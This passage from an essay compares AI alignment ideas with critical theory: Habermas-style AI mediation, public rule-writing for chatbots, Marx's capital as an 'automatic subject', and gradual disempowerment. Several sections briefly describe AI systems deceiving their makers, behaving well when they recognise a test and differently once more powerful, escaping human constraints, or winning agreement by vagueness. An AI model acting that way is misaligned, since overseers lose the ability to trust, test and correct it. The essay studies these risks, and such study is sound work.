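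In April and May 2023 the machine also mediated a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to match the British population considered nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but views on Brexit didn't change.

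These are real effects, but the 56 per cent is a modest win over amateurs. The convergence may not have much to do with AI. Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won, and suggest that it may come from private mediation in general. Groups that read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator didn't converge, but their members couldn't argue with one another. The experiment therefore doesn't compare the machine with free discussion, which is what Habermas was writing about.

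### Agreement without argument

Most of the machine's critics make a similar complaint. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that participants produce and grade opinions alone and in private while a machine connects them. They don't choose the subject either, because a language model generated the questions and the designers removed any that seemed likely to offend. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal around which to organise a discussion. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help deliberation but doubts whether an artificial generator of consensus would respect people's autonomy. A conference abstract from the Australian Political Studies Association compares such systems to sophisticated surveys.

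The critics are right that this isn't discourse in Habermas's sense. Someone who changes her mind after reading a well-written compromise hasn't necessarily heard the best argument against her view, and she can't ask the person who disagrees with her to explain. But ordinary meetings also fall short of his conditions, because confident people talk more and others keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Everyone who uses the machine gets the same chance to write, so it may do better than a meeting on equal participation but worse on mutual criticism. Tessler and colleagues also say that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a disagreement they still have.

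*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that AI systems should keep such conflicts visible rather than smooth them over. That would require a measure of success other than endorsement, which the machine's designers rewarded. A more capable mediator might learn to win endorsement by being vague or by persuading people to want less. Tessler and colleagues looked for one version of this problem and found no sign that a slant in the statements explained how people's views shifted. Anyone using a stronger system to settle real disputes would have to check again, because people can endorse an unfair settlement, just as recorded waits can be short where care is poor.

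People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI was going to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the sceptics stay away, the remaining participants can't speak for everyone affected.

### Public rules for models

The Habermas Machine helps people agree on political questions, but nothing obliges a company to follow their conclusions when it trains its models. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a framework for judging how much of a decision about AI an organisation has really handed to the public. According to its sample entry for the Habermas Machine, the system assumes that participants are already informed about the issue and does nothing to inform them. That would be a serious weakness in deciding how to train an AI system, a subject few citizens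 know much about.

One experiment came closer to letting the public write a model's rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and access for disabled people.

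Participants had far more say than users who can only press a thumbs-up button. Still, Anthropic and its partner chose who could take part, removed irrelevant statements and turned the rest into instructions for training. People outside the United States had no vote, though they use the same chatbots. Anthropic was also free to ignore the result. Habermas would have wanted participants to argue with one another, but they mostly voted.

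Later researchers want to ask even less of participants. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people who use an AI mediator still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It suggests that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would let far more people take part in some form, but it moves further from Habermas, because the people affected would no longer make or hear the arguments. They would also have to trust that their representatives had learned their views correctly, so the technical problem would recur for every citizen.

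The public vote in the 2023 experiment decided which rules a model should follow, but researchers still had to test how well it followed them. They trained one model on the public's rules and another on the company's, then tested both. The two were about equally good at language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias.

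## Could critical theory take up the risk of misaligned AI?

Some Marxists have already taken up the risk of misaligned AI. They compare superintelligence with capital, which in their view escaped human control long ago, or argue that competition for profit makes a catastrophe more likely. Some AI researchers have moved closer to critical theory by describing how people could slowly lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any machine rebelling. Critical theorists could adopt most of this without much difficulty. They would find it harder to accept that a system might deceive its makers in pursuit of its own aims, because many of them think that attributing aims to a machine is the kind of mistake their theory should expose.

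### Marx's automatic subject

In Marx's *Capital*, a weaver sells linen and buys a Bible with the money. The exchange ends there because he has what he wanted. A capitalist starts with money instead. Marx wrote this process as M–C–M′, in which money (M) buys materials and labour (C), and the capitalist sells the product for a larger sum (M′). The only purpose is to end up with more money, and £110 can start the next round just as well as £100 started the last, so the process has no natural stopping point.

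A capitalist who stops reinvesting profits loses ground to competitors who continue. Suppose two mill owners each have £100 of capital and make 10 per cent a year. One gives her profits to her workers and the other reinvests his. After twenty years she still has £100, while he has £100 × 1.1²⁰, or about £673. He can afford better machines and sell at a lower price, so she has to copy him or close. Marx concluded that a capitalist's character matters little, because he acts as capital personified. Marx called capital an "automatic subject" because it expands through the actions of many people, none of whom steers the whole process.

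Marxists disagree about how literally to take this. The first English translators avoided the phrase and wrote that value "assumes an automatically active character". Some readers think Marx was describing an illusion that capitalism creates. Others, including a German school called value criticism, think that capital really rules people, even though it consists only of what people do.

Tomasz Konicz, who wrote about AI and the culture industry, belongs to this school. In a 2019 lecture he discussed the rule of machines in terms of the automatic subject. In his view, people who dread being ruled by machines in the future overlook the blind process that already rules them. Machine rule, he thinks, would continue that process in another form rather than end a free society.

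Comparing AI to capital makes the orthogonality thesis easier for a Marxist to accept. Capital already combines enormous productive ability with an aim, endless growth, that hardly anyone would choose for its own sake. But capital can act only through people. Workers can strike, customers can stop buying, and parliaments can change property law. An AI agent can transfer money or copy a file without persuading or paying anyone. So a Marxist can't assume that a remedy for capital would also work for AI.

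### Could capital do without people?

Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff asked this question in *Inhuman Power* (2019). They expected AI to become what Marx called a general condition of production, like roads or electricity, which every company has to use. They then considered what artificial general intelligence would mean for Marx's theory of value.

In Marx's theory, only human labour creates surplus value. Many of his followers find this reassuring, because it means capital will always need some workers. *Inhuman Power* argues that workers differ from machines in Marx's theory because they can learn any kind of work, and that a general AI could do this too. If so, it could create surplus value, and capitalism could continue without human beings.

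This would change the rate of profit given by Marx's formula, p = s / (c + v), which was 20 per cent when c was 80 and v and s were both 20. If 40 of the 80 pays for general AI that creates value at the same rate as the workers, then c is 40, v and s are both 60, and the rate is 60 per cent. Replacing people would no longer reduce the rate of profit in the way Marx expected.

Most economists reject Marx's theory of value and don't need it to see that machines could make people redundant. The argument matters more to Marxists, because it removes one of their main reasons for thinking that capital will always depend on workers. It also contradicts Pasquinelli's labour theory, in which AI never stops depending on people. But a general AI that makes capital independent of people may still do everything its owners want, so the book's argument about value doesn't show that AI would disobey them.

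### Profit and haste

Competition for profit could make a catastrophe more likely even if Marx was wrong about value. *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely's summary of his 2024 article for the socialist magazine, describes a compliant general AI as capitalists' ideal worker, since it would never take a bathroom break, join a union or draw a wage. If one copy could do most of a person's job for a few dollars a day, its owner would want to run as many copies as possible. Such a system might soon be the most valuable thing in existence, and Lovely thinks it might be harder to shut down than the New York Stock Exchange.

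The profit motive is dangerous here because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is thinking of skipping a safety test. Skipping it would raise the company's chance of winning a $500 billion market by 10 percentage points, a gain of $50 billion on average. It would also raise the chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point. The disaster would destroy the company, which makes an average loss of $10 billion, so a company that counts only its own money skips the test. If the disaster would also cost everyone else $100 trillion, they bear an average loss of $1 trillion for the company's gain of $50 billion. (These numbers are invented.)

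Institutions without shareholders can also be reckless. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, which killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat for years. A government has more to consider than revenue, including the safety of its own population, but it can also hide its failures more easily than a company can. Profit is therefore one of several causes of haste, though probably the strongest at present, since companies build the leading models.

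Lovely's friends on the left tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, which he finds "not exactly reassuring". As with Leggett's corporate market machine, the failure to control capitalism makes a failure to control AI seem more likely. Neither this argument nor the one about competition shows that AI systems will acquire unwanted goals, but both explain why companies might release a system with such goals before checking it properly.

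### A warning in a Communist Party journal

青原 (2026) discussed the threat of superintelligence in the November 2026 issue of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival.

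The warning is one sentence in a long passage about more familiar dangers, such as forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay then turns to inequality between countries. According to the World Bank figures it cites, a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. It argues that export controls and exclusive groups of countries undermine the trust that cooperation requires.

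jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

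So a writer can use Marxist vocabulary and still discuss the risk of misaligned AI, but the essay makes little use of Marx to explain the danger. 青原 uses "new quality productive forces", a party slogan about advanced technology, to praise what AI can do for development.

唐 (2026), in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the questions of our time about AI"), comes closer to a social theory of misalignment. Tang Shiqi (唐士其), a professor of international relations at Peking University, asks how people can go on using a tool that is cleverer than they are. He suggests that AI might make possible the life Marx imagined in a communist society, where people hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and criticise after dinner. But he regards AI as a mirror of human intelligence that may think further than people do. He expects control, deception, plunder and war to appear in its thinking because they are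 part of the world it learns from. He writes that people's relations with AI will be complicated and dangerous until they treat one another humanely.

This gives a critical theorist a way to explain where some bad aims come from. A model trained on a lot of text about fraud may learn how to commit it. But the agent that hoarded keys and ignored the chests learned the wrong goal because collecting keys had led to open chests in training, not because it was copying anyone's greed. A kinder society would still have to deal with such errors.

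Some scholars already discuss ideas from critical theory and AI alignment together. 陈 (2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理*, uses Weber's distinction between instrumental reason and reasoning about values, which the Frankfurt School adopted, to discuss the conflict between those who want to speed AI up and those who want to align superintelligence first. In Germany, Autenrieth and Schluchter (2025), in *Menschliche Existenz, (Nicht)Nachhaltigkeit & Künstliche Intelligenz*, argue that researchers in media education should contribute to work on alignment. They point out that power relations influence scientific knowledge, and take seriously the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. They say that alignment should make AI follow human values and society's goals, but this leaves open who decides what those are.

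### How people could lose control slowly

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger in terms much closer to social theory than Bostrom's. They apply "alignment" to whole societies as well as machines. An economy or a state is aligned in their sense if it mostly produces what people want. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically.
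2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems need their work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people's influence weakens in both respects.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A failure in one system makes failures in the others worse, for example when companies use their money to influence laws.
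6. People could end up unable to affect what happens to them, and perhaps unable to obtain food.

People in rich countries can buy a cup of coffee even though the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it mostly work for their own benefit. They supply it because customers have money, usually because somebody needs those customers' work. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of the American economy and the share that pays for labour at about 60 per cent. If AI did most of the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

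States also need people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government spends £10 billion a year on schools, which raise the value of what people produce by £50 billion. With taxes at 40 per cent, it gets back £20 billion, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue will keep the schools open. If AI later does four-fifths of the work, and the same schools raise production by only £10 billion, the government gets back £4 billion and loses £6 billion. A ruler who cared about children would still fund the schools, but one who cared only about revenue would no longer have a reason to.

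Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines that obey whoever commands them would remove this limit on a government, along with much of the threat of revolution. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and can ignore their citizens. This isn't inevitable, since Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, so people may need to secure their political rights before a state stops needing their taxes.

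Culture has also depended on people because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, spread and consumed most ideas, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because AI systems still produce culture mainly for human audiences. A nearer danger is that companies will use AI to find out faster what people can't resist.

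Attempts to repair one system may weaken another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages. But citizens whose taxes used to fund the state now depend on it, and the government gains a new way to pressure them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, restricting what AI may own or decide, and strengthening democratic institutions, but they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

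In this account, every AI system could follow the rules and do just what its owner asked, while competition pushed owners to delegate more and more. Schubert's banal takeover, in which people lose their abilities through lack of practice, could be part of the same process. This account of the danger would also pass the two tests in the Marxist essay in &&&, because it doesn't take wages for granted and a socialist planning office could become just as dependent on machines.

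### Risks that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or does damage from which humanity can't recover. The usual example is a superintelligence that takes over. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some further event makes it collapse.

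For example, suppose a hospital system has 100 units of spare capacity, loses 20 a year to cyberattacks and staff shortages, and restores 12 a year. After ten years it has 100 − 10 × 8 = 20 units left. An epidemic that uses 30 units would have been manageable at the start but now overwhelms the system. Someone who studied only the epidemic would miss the decade of lost capacity, which is most of the cause.

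Kasirzadeh imagines a "perfect storm" in 2040. Forged videos have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. These harms reinforce one another. When people resist surveillance, for instance, the government responds with more of it. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it does not show how likely such a collapse is. A scenario that requires many things to go wrong together is less probable than any one of them, though many different combinations could have a similar result.

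In her account society collapses, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* the economy might grow quickly while people lost their influence over it. In both, surveillance or unemployment could contribute to an existential catastrophe, so a critical theorist who accepts them has less need to choose between present and future harms. But neither account requires an AI system with unwanted goals, so a critical theorist could accept both without taking up the risk of misaligned AI in the sense that worries Bostrom.

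### When the system no longer needs people

Habermas provides the closest comparison in critical theory. In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, he used "lifeworld" for the shared language, habits and norms that people rely on to understand one another, and "system" for markets and the state administration. In a market, a customer doesn't have to convince the baker that she deserves bread, because she can pay for it.

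Habermas called the system's intrusion into the lifeworld "colonisation". A welfare office, for example, may have to classify an old man's loneliness as a type of need and give him a payment, although he wanted company. A school may teach whatever inspectors can check. Habermas thought that people who live like this lose their sense of meaning and their ties to others, because no payment or order can produce these.

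But in Habermas's account the system also depends on people, who supply the economy with labour and spending and the state with taxes and loyalty. In return they receive wages, goods, public services and political decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI makes people's side of these exchanges unnecessary. This differs from Habermas's own worry, which was that the system would intrude too far into people's lives.

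In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas argued that a state which steps in to prevent an economic crisis takes on the blame for what happens next. If it can't justify its decisions, it loses support, and people may lose the motivation to work and obey, which both the state and the economy rely on. This resembles how burdens shift in *Gradual Disempowerment* and how disruptions spread in Kasirzadeh's scenario. But a loss of support forces a government to change only if it needs supporters. A government with automated factories and police could survive a crisis of legitimacy that would have brought down an earlier one.

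Habermas can also improve on the newer theory. Kulveit and colleagues judge a society by whether it gives people what they want, though they acknowledge that culture influences those wants. Suppose AI companions taught people to want only what an AI-run economy could supply cheaply. This economy would be well aligned by the test of satisfied preferences. Habermas could object that people had never had the chance to discuss and question these wants together. His standard is harder to measure, but it identifies a loss that a satisfaction survey would miss.

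### Who would resist?

Strikes, parties and mass movements play little part in either theory of slow catastrophe. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both for technological determinism because, in his view, they include only feedback that worsens the danger and leave out resistance that might slow or reverse it. He quotes the phrase "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives" from *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which a critical theorist would recognise the habit of describing human decisions as natural events.

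Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also proposes the idea of a social singularity, a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. For example, millions of office workers who believed they were about to lose their jobs might strike or elect a government that restricted AI.

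He is right that people could act while companies still need them. Workers who see the danger early have more bargaining power than they would after being replaced. But resistance can also speed up automation. Employers have often brought in machines to defeat strikes, and a government that feared its own soldiers would have an extra reason to buy robots. The charge of determinism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation and conclude that people can still intervene, but they doubt that these methods will keep working once the people who use them are no longer needed.

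### What carries over

Many of the claims that alignment researchers make have a counterpart in critical theory, but the match is never exact.

| Alignment claim | Nearest concept in critical theory | What carries over | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great ability can go with almost any goal | Instrumental reason | Skill in finding means doesn't produce good ends | Horkheimer was criticising a society, whereas orthogonality would hold in any society |
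| Almost any goal gives reason to gain resources | The automatic subject | Expansion can continue without anyone wanting it for its own sake | Capital acts only through people, who can refuse |
| Developers race and cut corners | Competition among capitals | Cautious companies lose to reckless ones | States without capitalists also race |
| People lose control gradually | Colonisation of the lifeworld | Money and administration escape public discussion | Habermas's system still needed workers and loyal citizens |
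| A system deceives its makers | Ideology | Good appearances can hide a harmful reality | Ideology needs no deceiver, and its believers are usually sincere |

The losses in the first four rows are manageable. A Marxist can admit that states race each other and remain a Marxist, and a follower of Habermas can add that automation might free the system from its dependence on people. In the last row, though, the danger itself is lost. Alignment researchers fear that a system might behave well because it has recognised a test, then behave differently once it has more power. Theorists of power can explain why a company was too rushed to test the system properly, but someone has to study the system itself to find out whether its good behaviour will last.

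### Can a machine have aims of its own?

Many critical theorists would reject that last question as an example of reification. In *Mythos der Maschine?*, an editorial in the left-wing German journal *PROKLA*, Heiland, Schütt and colleagues (2024) quote the writer Dietmar Dath, who says that anyone who talks about "die KI" (the AI) has already been fooled, because it sounds as if a new female colleague had arrived. They prefer to think of AI as the result of collective work. Following Pasquinelli, they regard its personification as a typical effect of ideology, an effect that stories about superintelligence strengthen.

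The advice is useful when a manager says that "the algorithm" dismissed someone. But it depends on two claims that aren't always both true. The claim about origin is that a thing's apparent power comes from relations between people. The claim about dependence is that the thing has this power only as long as people go on acting as they do. Both are true of money, because banknotes would be worthless if everyone refused them. A guard dog also owes its existence to human relations, since people bred dogs for the job to protect their property. But it may bite a visitor even if its owner has told it not to and nobody wants the visitor hurt.

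Today's AI systems resemble the dog in one respect. 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises a September 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wrote that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it, and that no laboratory has solved how to monitor and align it. According to the report, one difficulty is that models now reason while they use tools and work with people and other AI systems, which makes it harder to preserve a private draft of their reasoning for people to inspect. OpenAI benefits from making its products sound impressive, but it is well known outside the company too that engineers cannot explain a model line by line, as they could an ordinary program.

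Critical theorists could revise the charge of reification by dropping the inference from origin and keeping the claim about dependence. The charge would then apply to treating a power as independent when it would end if people stopped cooperating with it, but not to merely saying that an AI system has aims, in the thin sense of steering persistently towards an outcome. Researchers could investigate whether a particular system has such aims by changing its circumstances and seeing what it does.

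Marxists already say that capital strives to expand, and most of them don't mean that it has a mind or that any particular person is secretly in charge. If an economy can have a direction that none of its members intended, it's hard to see why a machine couldn't have one that its engineers didn't intend. A strict defender of the charge would answer that capital's direction still consists of what people do, whereas an AI system's direction would belong to an object. That difference is real, but it makes the machine more worrying, because people can't change its aims just by changing how they treat one another.

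On the revised definition, the charge of ideology is often correct today. People supply AI systems with chips and electricity, and a warehouse manager can switch off the software that sets the pace of work. A sentence like "the machines have taken over" hides decisions that managers could reverse. But the charge would become less accurate as AI took over the work of running power stations, making chips and guarding buildings. The sentence could eventually become a correct description, and we could tell when only from evidence about who can still stop which systems.

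The revision is politically risky because companies could use it as an excuse. Air Canada tried a similar excuse after its chatbot misinformed a grieving passenger about a discount, arguing in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. A theorist can say that a system had an aim nobody gave it and still blame the company that released the system, just as an owner can be liable for a dog's bite.

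Taking up the risk of misaligned AI would require critical theory to qualify Horkheimer's hope that people who recognised an apparently natural force as their own activity could take control of it together. This works for markets, because a market exists only as long as people trade. It may not work for an AI system that can operate without them, however clearly they understand who built it and why. A critical theorist who accepted this could still explain society in order to change it, but would have to add that some changes are possible only for a limited time. For example, power-station workers can cut off a data centre only as long as it depends on them for electricity.
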